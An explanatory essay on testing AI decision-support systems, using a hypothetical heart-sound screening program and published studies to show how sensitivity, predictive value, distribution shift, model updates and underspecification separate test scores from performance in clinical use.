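# Testing AI systems that people work with, inside and outside their anticipated use

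## What a test score claims about a system in use

Many AI systems produce a score, a label or a draft and leave the decision to a person. A radiologist reads a scan that a program has marked up, a judge sets bail with a risk score in the file, and a driver watches over software that steers. Developers usually measure such a system by running it on examples with known answers and counting its mistakes. Hospitals, courts and regulators also need to know whether people decide better with the system than without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI performs in tests before release and in the real world. Part of that gap involves how people use AI. Standard evaluation methods concentrate on what a model can do and largely overlook how people adapt to it, misuse it or rely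 on it too much, according to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026).

### From a heart sound to a patient's outcome

A hypothetical program flags abnormal heart sounds. Its developers want general practitioners to use it at routine appointments with older patients to decide who needs an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows whether a heart valve leaks or has narrowed. This is the program's anticipated use, meaning the task, users and conditions the developers have in mind when they design their tests.

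The developers first collect data from four hospitals, where nurses record the heart sounds of 5,000 patients with an electronic stethoscope. Each patient also has an echocardiogram, which supplies the correct answer, or label, of valve disease or no valve disease. The developers set aside 1,000 patients as the test set, which they keep out of training and use to score the model. The model is a mathematical function that turns a recording into a number between 0 and 1. Training on the other 4,000 patients adjusts the model's internal parameters, often millions of them, until the numbers are high for patients with valve disease and low for the rest. The developers then pick a threshold, say 0.6, above which the screen will show "refer". They run the finished program on the test set and publish the score.

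The developers computed their score before release, and the chain gets longer afterwards. A doctor decides which patients to record and where on the chest to put the stethoscope. The screen shows the system's advice. The doctor also knows that this patient gets breathless on the stairs and had a clear scan last year, and she decides whether to follow the advice. A referred patient waits for the scan, may miss the appointment, and may not have a valve worth treating. If the patient is treated, the treatment may not help. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person sees the system's output and decides what to do.

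Verification means checking that a product meets its written specification, for instance that the program flags at least 75% of the diseased patients in the test set. Validation means showing that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing from NIST, the US standards agency, adds that validation, unlike verification, requires insight into the user. But *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) points out that machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for the repeated scoring of a model during training to tune it, so a "validated" heart-sound model may never have been used by a doctor. The terms are still unsettled, and NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, invited comments on what testing, evaluation, verification and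 validation mean.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 test patients have valve disease. The program flags 320 of them and also wrongly flags 90 of the 600 healthy patients.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the program flags (320 of 400, or 80%). Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag (510 of 600, or 85%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease (320 of 410, or 78%). This last figure matters most to a doctor looking at a flag, but it carries over least well to other settings because it depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the program has the same sensitivity and specificity in a practice where 5% of patients have valve disease. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 400 of the 500 who have the disease and 1,425 of the 9,500 who do not, so only 22% of its flags are correct.

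Lowering the threshold would detect more diseased patients but also flag more healthy ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the diseased patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. But clinicians don't use an AUROC to decide whether to refer a patient. Chen, Lu and Simonetti, three statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, suggest also examining sensitivity and specificity at each threshold that a clinician might plausibly use (*Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical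 Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, 2023).

An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. If doctors refer 60 of 100 diseased patients with the program and 50 of 100 without it, the odds of referral are 60/40 = 1.5 and 50/50 = 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The referral rate is only a fifth higher with the program, so an odds ratio of 1.5 does not mean that patients are one and a half times as likely to be referred.

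A 95% confidence interval expresses how far a figure might be off because the testers happened to sample these patients and not others. If they repeated the sampling many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. For a sensitivity of 80% measured on 400 diseased patients, the interval runs from about 76% to 84%. On 40 patients it runs from about 68% to 92%. The interval covers only this sampling error, and the analyst has to state what population the sample was drawn from. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

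Real heart-sound programs have scores similar to the invented one's. McDonald, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening*, trained a neural network on stethoscope recordings from British patients. On 263 test patients, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88), a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 82%. Fourteen general practitioners judged recordings from the same test set, and their pooled verdicts had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 64%. General practitioners may well do better with the program than without it, but this comparison didn't test that, because none of the doctors saw the program's output when making their decisions.

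### Test error and field error

Here are the average error of the model's output on test cases and the average error of the person's decision on field cases, side by side:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)}_{\text{test error}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L\big(h_j(u_j,\,g(z_j)),\,o_j\big)}_{\text{field error}}$$

No term on the left carries over unchanged to the right. On the left, *f* is the model, *x* a test recording, *y* its label, and ℓ a rule that scores each mistake. If ℓ is 1 for any wrong output and 0 otherwise, the invented program's test error is (80 + 90)/1,000, or 17%. On the right, *g* is the system as installed and *z* the recording that the doctor managed to make. The doctor's decision is *h*, which depends on the output and on *u*, everything else she knows. The outcome is *o*, and *L* measures how bad that decision is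 given that outcome.

| What differs | In the test | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 hospital patients, recorded before release | Whoever comes to the practice |
| System | The model at one threshold | The installed version, with its filters, display and updates |
| Inputs | Recordings by trained nurses | Recordings by a doctor in a hurry |
| Decision-maker | Nobody; the output counts as the decision | A doctor who can overrule the output |
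| Outcome measured | Agreement with a label | What becomes of the patient |

Any row can break the inference from test error to field error, and strength in the other four does not make up for it.

The cases in the test set and in a real screening population differ in severity as well as in number. McDonald and colleagues deliberately recruited from hospitals, including valve clinics, so that 45% of their patients had significant disease. They expect both the positive predictive value and the sensitivity to be lower in a real screening population, since severe disease is easier to hear. In the test set, their program detected 94% of severe mitral valve leaks but 75% of moderate ones. The 22% calculated above assumed that sensitivity would stay at 80%, so it was too high.

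A system can score higher by refusing to read difficult inputs. Chen and colleagues imagine two phone apps that use the same algorithm to diagnose skin disease, but app A rejects more photographs as too poor to read. App A will look more accurate if some of the photographs it rejects are hard cases rather than bad pictures. In the heart example, suppose the program refuses 50 of the 400 diseased recordings and flags 320 of the remaining 350. Its sensitivity is 91% if the testers drop the refusals and 80% if they count them as misses. Chen and colleagues recommend checking this worst case.

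Inputs can matter more than the choice of model. McDonald and colleagues' program detected 93% of patients with significant narrowing of the aortic valve when it had recordings from three places on the chest, but 57% when it had a recording from the mitral position alone. The 93% figure therefore doesn't apply when a doctor saves a minute by recording in only one place.

The decision-maker's effect takes only a little arithmetic. Let *s* be the program's sensitivity, *a* the chance that the doctor refers a diseased patient whom the program flags, and *b* the chance that she refers a diseased patient whom it does not flag. Then

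$$\text{sensitivity of doctor and program together} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b.$$

With *s* = 0.80, *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.25, the result is 65%. This is lower than the program's own 80% but higher than the 44% sensitivity for significant valve disease that the review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* reports for unaided general practitioners.

The values of *a* and *b* are made up, but real studies show the same pattern. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, ask whether a person and a system together do better on average than either does alone. In the six clinical settings that they reanalysed, assisted clinicians did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, the combination did better than either alone. A team can therefore do better or worse than the model does by itself. The shortfall can be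 large, as it was for members of the public who consulted chatbots that scored far better on their own.

The outcome a test measures may also differ from the one that matters in use. *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings* (Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which teams built programs to interpret heart sounds from 1,452 mostly young patients in Brazil. One specialist listened to the recordings and labelled the murmurs, without saying whether they were harmless. Other experts labelled heart function as normal or abnormal after a full work-up that included an echocardiogram. Murmurs were present in about 20% of cases and abnormal function in 48%, so a perfect detector of labelled murmurs would have found at most about two in five of the abnormal hearts. There is a similar gap in results for commercial software. The review *Emerging Artificial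 Intelligence Tools* lists a sensitivity of 86% in work on detecting pathological murmurs, and 39% for murmur-analysis software when the target was valve disease. Those figures come from different studies, so the label may not explain the whole difference, but a buyer who saw only the 86% would greatly overestimate how well the software detects valve disease.

Even a correct diagnosis does not ensure that a patient gets healthier. Reyna and colleagues tried to bring test scores closer to patient outcomes by scoring programs on the estimated costs of screening and of timely, delayed and missed treatment. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a sound interpretation of a score does not by itself justify acting on it. They say the decision rule must also reflect the value of the possible actions, treat subgroups fairly and avoid harmful side effects on the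 wider system.

### Why the held-out test is still sound

The 17% in the invented test is a good estimate of how often this model would err on fresh cases from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for this inference: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough cases.

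The reasoning resembles an opinion poll. Once the developers have fixed the model, every possible patient is either one it gets right or one it gets wrong, and the test set is a random sample of those patients. How the model works makes no difference. A result called Hoeffding's inequality, which *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) applies to this case, gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error on *n* cases lies within

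$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true error. For 1,000 patients and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) the margin is 4.3 percentage points, which puts the true error between about 13% and 21%. The formula contains no term for the size of the model. Error on the training data offers no such guarantee, because a large neural network can memorise its training examples even when their labels are random.

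The guarantee also covers several models, provided that the developers fix them all before seeing any test results. For *k* models, 2*k* replaces the 2 inside the logarithm, so testing 100 models raises the margin only to 6.4 points. The guarantee no longer holds if developers see a score, change the model and test again on the same patients, because the test set is then no longer a fresh sample. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the best-scoring model's test error will then understate its true error, "sometimes substantially".

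Reusing a test set seems to do less damage in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared scores on reused and single-use test sets in over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Careful organisers still take precautions. Reyna and colleagues kept each patient's recordings within a single part of the data and let each team run one entry on the final test set. A NIST programme announced in July 2026 keeps its test data inaccessible to developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

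The other limit is that a score applies only to data from the "same source" as the test data, and keeping the test data secret does not remove this limit. Developers commonly split one database at random, and Chen and colleagues warn that test data obtained in this way resemble the training data too closely. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, observe that in current practice developers either do not know how the training and test data relate to the data met in operation or simply assume that the relation is close. Even a small change of source can lower a score. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking held. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the researchers attributed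 the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were put together rather than to years of reuse, because the drop was smaller for newer models. Engineers call a difference between the test cases and the cases met in use distribution shift, and here a small shift occurred even though the researchers tried to avoid it.

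## How test data fall behind the world they describe

A test case pairs an input *x*, such as a heart recording, with its label *y*, such as valve disease. There are two equivalent ways to write the probability of meeting a particular pair:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is how common a kind of recording is, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the chance that a patient with that recording has the disease. In the second version, *p*(*y*) is how common the disease is, and *p*(*x* | *y*) describes what diseased and healthy hearts sound like. A distribution shift changes at least one of these terms between the test and the field. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023) sorts shifts by which term changes while the other term in the same version stays fixed.

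| Kind of shift | In the test | In the field | Heart-sound example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the inputs change | $p_{test}(x)\,p_{test}(y\mid x)$ | $p_{field}(x)\,p_{test}(y\mid x)$ | Doctors record in noisier rooms |
| Label shift: the frequency of outcomes changes | $p_{test}(y)\,p_{test}(x\mid y)$ | $p_{field}(y)\,p_{test}(x\mid y)$ | Fewer patients have valve disease |
| Concept shift: the relation between input and outcome changes | $p_{test}(x)\,p_{test}(y\mid x)$ | $p_{test}(x)\,p_{field}(y\mid x)$ | A new guideline changes which valve leaks count as disease |

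Covariate shift can raise a program's error rate even though a given recording still means what it meant before. Suppose the program gets 5% of clear recordings wrong and 25% of noisy ones. If a tenth of the test recordings are noisy, its test error is 7%. In a practice where half of them are noisy, its error is 15%. Developers can calculate this in advance if they have measured both error rates, but they can't do so for kinds of recording that the test set lacked. Piratla adds that a model may have learned incidental features that went along with the label in the training data but don't elsewhere. He cites speech recognition software that got 4% of words wrong for American accents and between 11% and 55% for Indian ones.

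### When the disease becomes rarer

Label shift does its damage through the positive predictive value. Writing π for the prevalence,

$$\text{positive predictive value}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}.$$

Among 10,000 patients with a disease prevalence of 10%, a program with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% flags 900 of the 1,000 diseased patients and 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones, so half of its flags are correct. At a prevalence of 2%, it flags 180 of the 200 diseased patients and 980 of the 9,800 healthy ones, so only about 16% of its flags (180 of 1,160) are correct.

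The model has not changed. Its sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy are all still 90%. Its AUROC is also unchanged, because it compares one diseased patient with one healthy patient, regardless of how many there are of each. A doctor who learned to trust the flags when half of them were right could not tell from any of these figures that a smaller share is right now.

She might get a warning from the number of flags, which has dropped from 18% of patients to 11.6%. If sensitivity and specificity really are unchanged, the hospital can even recover the new prevalence from the flag rate *q*, without a single new echocardiogram:

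$$\pi=\frac{q-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{0.116-0.10}{0.80}=2\%.$$

The flag rate would also drop to 11.6% if prevalence had stayed at 10% but a fault in the stethoscopes had cut sensitivity to 26%. The program would then be missing about three-quarters of the sick, and the hospital would need new echocardiograms to discover this.

So a hospital can detect a change in the inputs without fresh answers by comparing new recordings with old ones, but it can't tell from this whether the model is making more mistakes. It can infer a change in prevalence only by assuming that nothing else has changed. A pure concept shift doesn't show up in the recordings or the flags. If cardiologists redefine the disease, the program still produces the same outputs for the same sounds, even though some of them are now wrong.

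### Benchmarks of change between places and over time

Chasalow and Levy (2021) explain in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that a test set cannot match the field in every respect, because it would have to match on every variable and every combination of variables. Developers therefore have to find out by experiment how much a mismatch matters. The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used models that are small by today's standards, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they set out the method clearly.

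In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which the data a model would face in use differ from its training data in some realistic way. For one, they trained a model to spot tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new slides from the same hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a hospital not included in the training data. The accuracy of software that completes lines of program code fell less, from 75.4% to 67.9% on code from unfamiliar projects.

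Part of such a gap may come from the new place being harder, rather than from shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting heads of wheat in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and any model will struggle to separate the heads there. To allow for this, they compared two models on the same photographs. The model whose training data included the new regions scored 63.3% and the other scored 49.6%, so unfamiliarity accounts for the gap of nearly 14 points. The tumour comparison lacks this control, so some of its 23-point gap could come from more difficult slides.

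Koh and colleagues trained models to predict which pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations. A control ruled out shift as the cause, because training a model specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help. Koh and colleagues suspect that biased policing had made the records for those groups noisier.

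WILDS leaves out this dataset and others on which performance barely fell, including those for object recognition by self-driving cars in new locations and the rating of product reviews over time. Because it contains only datasets with large drops in performance, it shows how bad a shift can be but not how often shifts do harm.

The same caution applies to *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which also chose datasets on which performance dropped, but over time instead of between places. It trained models on data from before a cut-off date and tested them on data from after it.

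| Task | Score on the training period | Score on later years |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of pupils in yearbook photographs | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject category of a research paper | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but these six pairs average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. The models also did not always get steadily worse, since those trained on yearbooks from before 1970 did better on photographs from the early 1990s than on some from the 1980s. Yao and colleagues tried 13 training methods, several of them meant to make models robust to change, and none consistently beat ordinary training. Koh and colleagues had similar results with three such methods.

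Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, came closer to asking how common ageing is, since they deliberately avoided datasets with abrupt changes. They took 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and four standard kinds of model. For each combination they simulated thousands of releases. They trained the model on one year of data ending at a random date *t*₀, waited a random interval Δ*T*, and computed

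$$E_{rel}(\Delta T)=\frac{\text{mean squared error at } t_0+\Delta T}{\text{mean squared error at } t_0}.$$

A value of 2 means the error has doubled since release. Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. They don't say how large an increase counts as degradation, so the 91% may include some trivial increases.

On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then abruptly failed, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate for several years. Some models stayed accurate although the data had visibly drifted, and others failed although the data looked steady, so a model's inputs alone are an unreliable guide to whether it is still accurate. In the flight and hospital data, errors also rose and fell in a yearly cycle. A hospital that retested such a model every twelve months might never test it when its errors were highest.

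### Hospital software away from home

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, also sells models that compute risk scores from those records. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collects every test of these models by outsiders published from January 2018 to August 2025. It covers 22 studies, 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients, and compares the pooled results with Epic's own figures.

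| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC from outside studies | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |

The deterioration model performed about as well in outside studies as Epic had reported. So did a model of death in intensive care, which scored 0.89 in its one outside study, compared with Epic's 0.90. The readmission model did slightly worse than reported, and the other three did much worse. Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals with poor results may be less likely to publish them, so the true declines may be larger.

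For a hospital deciding whether to switch on a model, the last column matters more than the averages. Patel and colleagues calculated *I*², the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance in sampling. It was at least 93% for all five models. One study from Yale New Haven applied the same method to the deterioration model in seven hospitals and got AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.85. Although the pooled 0.79 is a fair summary of those hospitals, it is a poor predictor of how the model will perform at any one of them.

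Some of the spread arises because the studies tested the models on different kinds of patients. The readmission model's 0.51, no better than chance, comes from 467 patients who were all receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. Patients who resemble each other are harder to rank than a hospital's whole intake. Likewise, two of the three studies of the end-of-life model included only cancer patients, and the third, of 215,731 older adults, produced the 0.82. So only part of the gap between 0.89 and 0.76 reflects worse performance on the kind of patient a buyer may have in mind.

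The end-of-life studies also show a weakness in the prevalence formula, which assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. At a threshold of 45, the model had a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 98% among the older adults, 2.7% of whom died within the year. In the other study that used this threshold, the patients had metastatic cancer and 23% died. If a hospital used the older adults' sensitivity and specificity in the formula for such patients, it would expect 78% of flags to be correct. In the study, 38% were correct, because sensitivity was 63% and specificity 70%. The model flags many cancer patients who survive the year because their data still indicate illness. Both the frequency of the outcome and *p*(*x* | *y*) therefore differed between the two groups.

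A model can also lose its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, while still ranking people well by risk. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's opioid risk score in three large health systems. It ranked patients well (AUROC 0.815) but underestimated the risk of those who came to harm, and its sensitivity was very low.

Sepsis Watch, which Duke University built to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good recent example of a model that kept performing well in new hospitals and later years. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio, where the AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The test was demanding because, according to the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*,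 the training data came from a single university hospital in North Carolina in 2014 and 2015, while the Ohio visits took place during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021. The preprint gives several figures between 0.83 and 0.94 for the model's earlier performance at Duke, and the Ohio results show no clear loss against any of them. Duke staff led the evaluation, so a fully independent repeat would be welcome.

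Even here, the AUROC did not reflect a difference that nurses would notice. Valan and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that 20% of alerts would be correct. The model then caught 76%, 71% and 61% of sepsis cases at three of the departments, but only 27% at the fourth, which had the highest AUROC (0.960). The fourth department has no hospital attached. The most likely explanation is that sepsis is rarer there, so a threshold strict enough to keep 20% of alerts correct also misses most sepsis cases.

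Rigorous testing on outside data remains uncommon. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review of 84 studies, reports that few models had undergone it and that much of the research relied on the same few datasets.

### When the model changes and the evidence does not

Test results also become outdated when the developer replaces the model, even if the world has not changed. The old results are still true, but they describe a product that users are abandoning.

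Epic made this objection to the review. Its spokesperson told TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies had largely examined first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt newer ones to local data. For sepsis, the dates support the point about older models. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and the second in 2022. The first outside test of the second version at several health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and covered patients from August 2023 to March 2025. By then, hospitals had been able to buy the second version for about four years. But the old studies are still relevant to health care organisations using the first version. By Epic's own count, there were more than 100 of these in August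 2025, compared with 95 using the second version.

Wong and colleagues' study is useful more generally because the old model kept running unseen in the background after each health system switched to the new one. Both models scored the same patients, so comparing them makes it possible to check which lessons from the old version would have carried over to the new.

The new model did better than the old one at all four health systems and at every threshold, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Each system had first tuned the new model on its own past patients, so these figures don't apply to a hospital that skips that step.

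The newer version still performed unevenly across hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, which was an improvement, but most flags were still false alarms. Studies of the first version made these false alarms predictable, because they are caused by the rarity of sepsis and not by a peculiarity of one model.

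The new model also had a weakness that researchers could not have found by studying its predecessor. Epic advises users to disregard the new model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, because they are unreliable. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so the model could not provide a reliable warning for them.

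Developers replace general-purpose language models much faster than this. If a trial takes six months to set up, a year to run and six months to publish, it reports on a model that was current two years earlier. A trial completed in half the time still reports on a model from a year earlier. By the time either is published, its readers have moved on to later models.

A successor with higher benchmark scores may still do worse than the tested model in some respects. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) scored over 500 models on five properties, including accuracy on familiar data, robustness to shifts in the data and calibration, and found these properties largely independent of one another. It also cites a study of image-recognition networks in which early design improvements on ImageNet carried over to real-world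 datasets and later ones did not. Starting from a large model with broad prior training improved the paper's overall reliability score, as did more training data, and newer models usually have both. A successor will therefore probably be more reliable overall, but a hospital can't count on improvement in the particular property it needs.

The formula given earlier for a doctor and a program working together shows which results of an old trial may still apply to a new model. Their joint sensitivity is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*, where *s* is the program's sensitivity, and *a* and *b* are the chances that the doctor refers a diseased patient with and without a flag. A new model has a new *s*, which its developers can measure on a test set in days, but measuring *a* and *b* requires a study with people. With *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.25, raising *s* from 0.80 to 0.90 lifts the joint sensitivity from 65%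 to 70% if doctors behave as they did in the old trial. But if they trust the better program enough to stop referring patients without a flag, *b* falls to zero and the joint sensitivity rises only to 67.5%, half the expected gain.

A disappointing trial of an old model can therefore have two explanations. If the model was often wrong, its successor may have fixed the problem, and the trial is out of date. If doctors referred the same patients whatever the system advised, then *a* equals *b*, *s* drops out of the formula, and a more accurate model will change nothing until doctors start to respond to it. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the trial recorded both the system's advice and the doctors' decisions.

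## Design decisions that a test score does not reveal

Even if the world never changed, a test score would describe only one of the many systems the developers could have built from the same data. The heart-sound program has a sensitivity of 80% because its developers made a long series of choices, some of which they may not have recognized as choices. Ashmore and colleagues observe, for instance, that engineers often choose the type of model based on personal experience. The table lists eight typical decisions, with three plausible options for each.

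| Decision | Options for the heart-sound program | Effect on the test score |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to include | All patients; those over 65; those with clear recordings | Can change it |
| What counts as disease | Any faulty valve; moderate or severe; severe only | Can change it |
| What to do when a recording is missing | Drop the patient; fill in an average; train the model to cope | Can change it |
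| Architecture (the model's structure) | Small network; large network; decision trees | Can change it |
| Random seed | 1; 2; 3 | Can change it |
| Threshold | 0.5; 0.6; 0.7 | Changes sensitivity and specificity but not AUROC |
| Wording of the alert | "Refer"; "Consider a scan"; a bare percentage | None |
| Timing of the alert | During the examination; after it; in a weekly list | None |

The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It determines, for example, the model's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another.

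The first two decisions can change the test as well as the model. Severe valve leaks are easier to hear than moderate ones, so developers who count only severe leaks as disease will publish a higher sensitivity, even if their program is no better at detecting leaks.

Eight decisions with three options each give 3⁸ = 6,561 different systems. The first five decisions require developers to train 3⁵ = 243 models, and three thresholds for each model make 729 versions to score. Each version can use any of nine combinations of wording and timing, which do not affect its test score. A hospital would need 656,100 patients to try each system on just 100 of them. In practice, developers compare a few models on the test data, and doctors use one finished product.

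Developers who build on a language model make more decisions, even if they don't change the model itself. They write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. They choose sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. They may add retrieval, which looks up documents and puts them into the model's input. They also decide which tools the model can use, such as a calculator or a search engine. With three options for each of these four decisions, the number of possible combinations rises from 6,561 to 531,441.

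The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how well a model does on a test. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) examined language models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It tested one of them on school mathematics problems using four prompt templates with the same meaning. The choice of template had a dominant effect on accuracy, so some of the improvements that researchers have credited to new ways of generating text may come from the template. But not all models are this sensitive. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tried 58 prompts on six models that assigned scores, and compared the results with a gold standard. The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. Two models gave similar results with every prompt,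 while another, Magistral, did much better with four prompts than with the other 54. Developers therefore have to test whether their own model is sensitive to wording.

### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

Among the eight decisions, the seed looks the most harmless. A small example shows how it can matter. Let *x*₁ be 1 if a recording contains a murmur and 0 otherwise, and let *x*₂ be 1 if it contains a faint hum from equipment in the valve clinic. Suppose that in the hospital data every diseased patient has both and every healthy patient has neither. A model computes

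$$f(x)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2$$

and refers the patient if the result exceeds 0.6. Whatever the value of *w*, the output is 1 for every diseased patient and 0 for every healthy one, so every such model has a perfect test score. A general practitioner's surgery has no hum, so *x*₂ is always 0 and a patient with a murmur scores *w*. A model with *w* = 0.9 refers this patient, and a model with *w* = 0.3 does not. The training data contain nothing that favours 0.9 over 0.3, so the seed may decide.

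D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named this problem. Underspecification is the situation in which many models score equally on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. Their method for detecting it has four steps:

1. Fix the training data, the architecture and the training procedure.
2. Train the model several times, changing only the seed.
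3. Confirm that the resulting models score almost the same on the ordinary test set.
4. Run stress tests, which probe the models in ways that the ordinary test does not, and compare the spread of results with the spread in step 3.

A stress test can score the models separately on subgroups, on altered data or on data from a new source, or it can change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. If the models agree on the ordinary test but disagree on a stress test, the data and the training procedure did not determine the behaviour that the stress test measures.

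D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A buyer who expected pixelated pictures would have had good reason to prefer some copies to others, but could not have identified the better ones from their ordinary test scores.

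In another experiment, 15 models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. The models differed in random seed and in one component of the network, and they scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the ordinary test. Doctors order many blood tests at regular hours, so a model can learn from the time of a blood test as well as its result. When the researchers shifted these times in the data, the models' results diverged. Some alerts also switched on or off, so whether a patient triggered a warning could depend on which of the 15 models the hospital used.

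These experiments are six years old, and today's models are far larger. BiT, a larger image-recognition model in the same paper, showed the same effect, so the early evidence did not suggest that size solves the problem. There is less evidence for language models, because each extra seed requires another training run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new runs, nine seeds at each of five sizes, and described the effects of unstable training on later performance as "still understudied". Its largest model has 410 million parameters, which is tiny compared with the leading models.

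In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differ between models trained with different seeds. Their results offer some support for the idea that scale helps. The models' predictions diverged early in training, then converged again faster in larger models and never in smaller ones. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which may matter for a medical system. But agreement on average text does not rule out underspecification, since the copies of ResNet-50 also agreed on average photographs.

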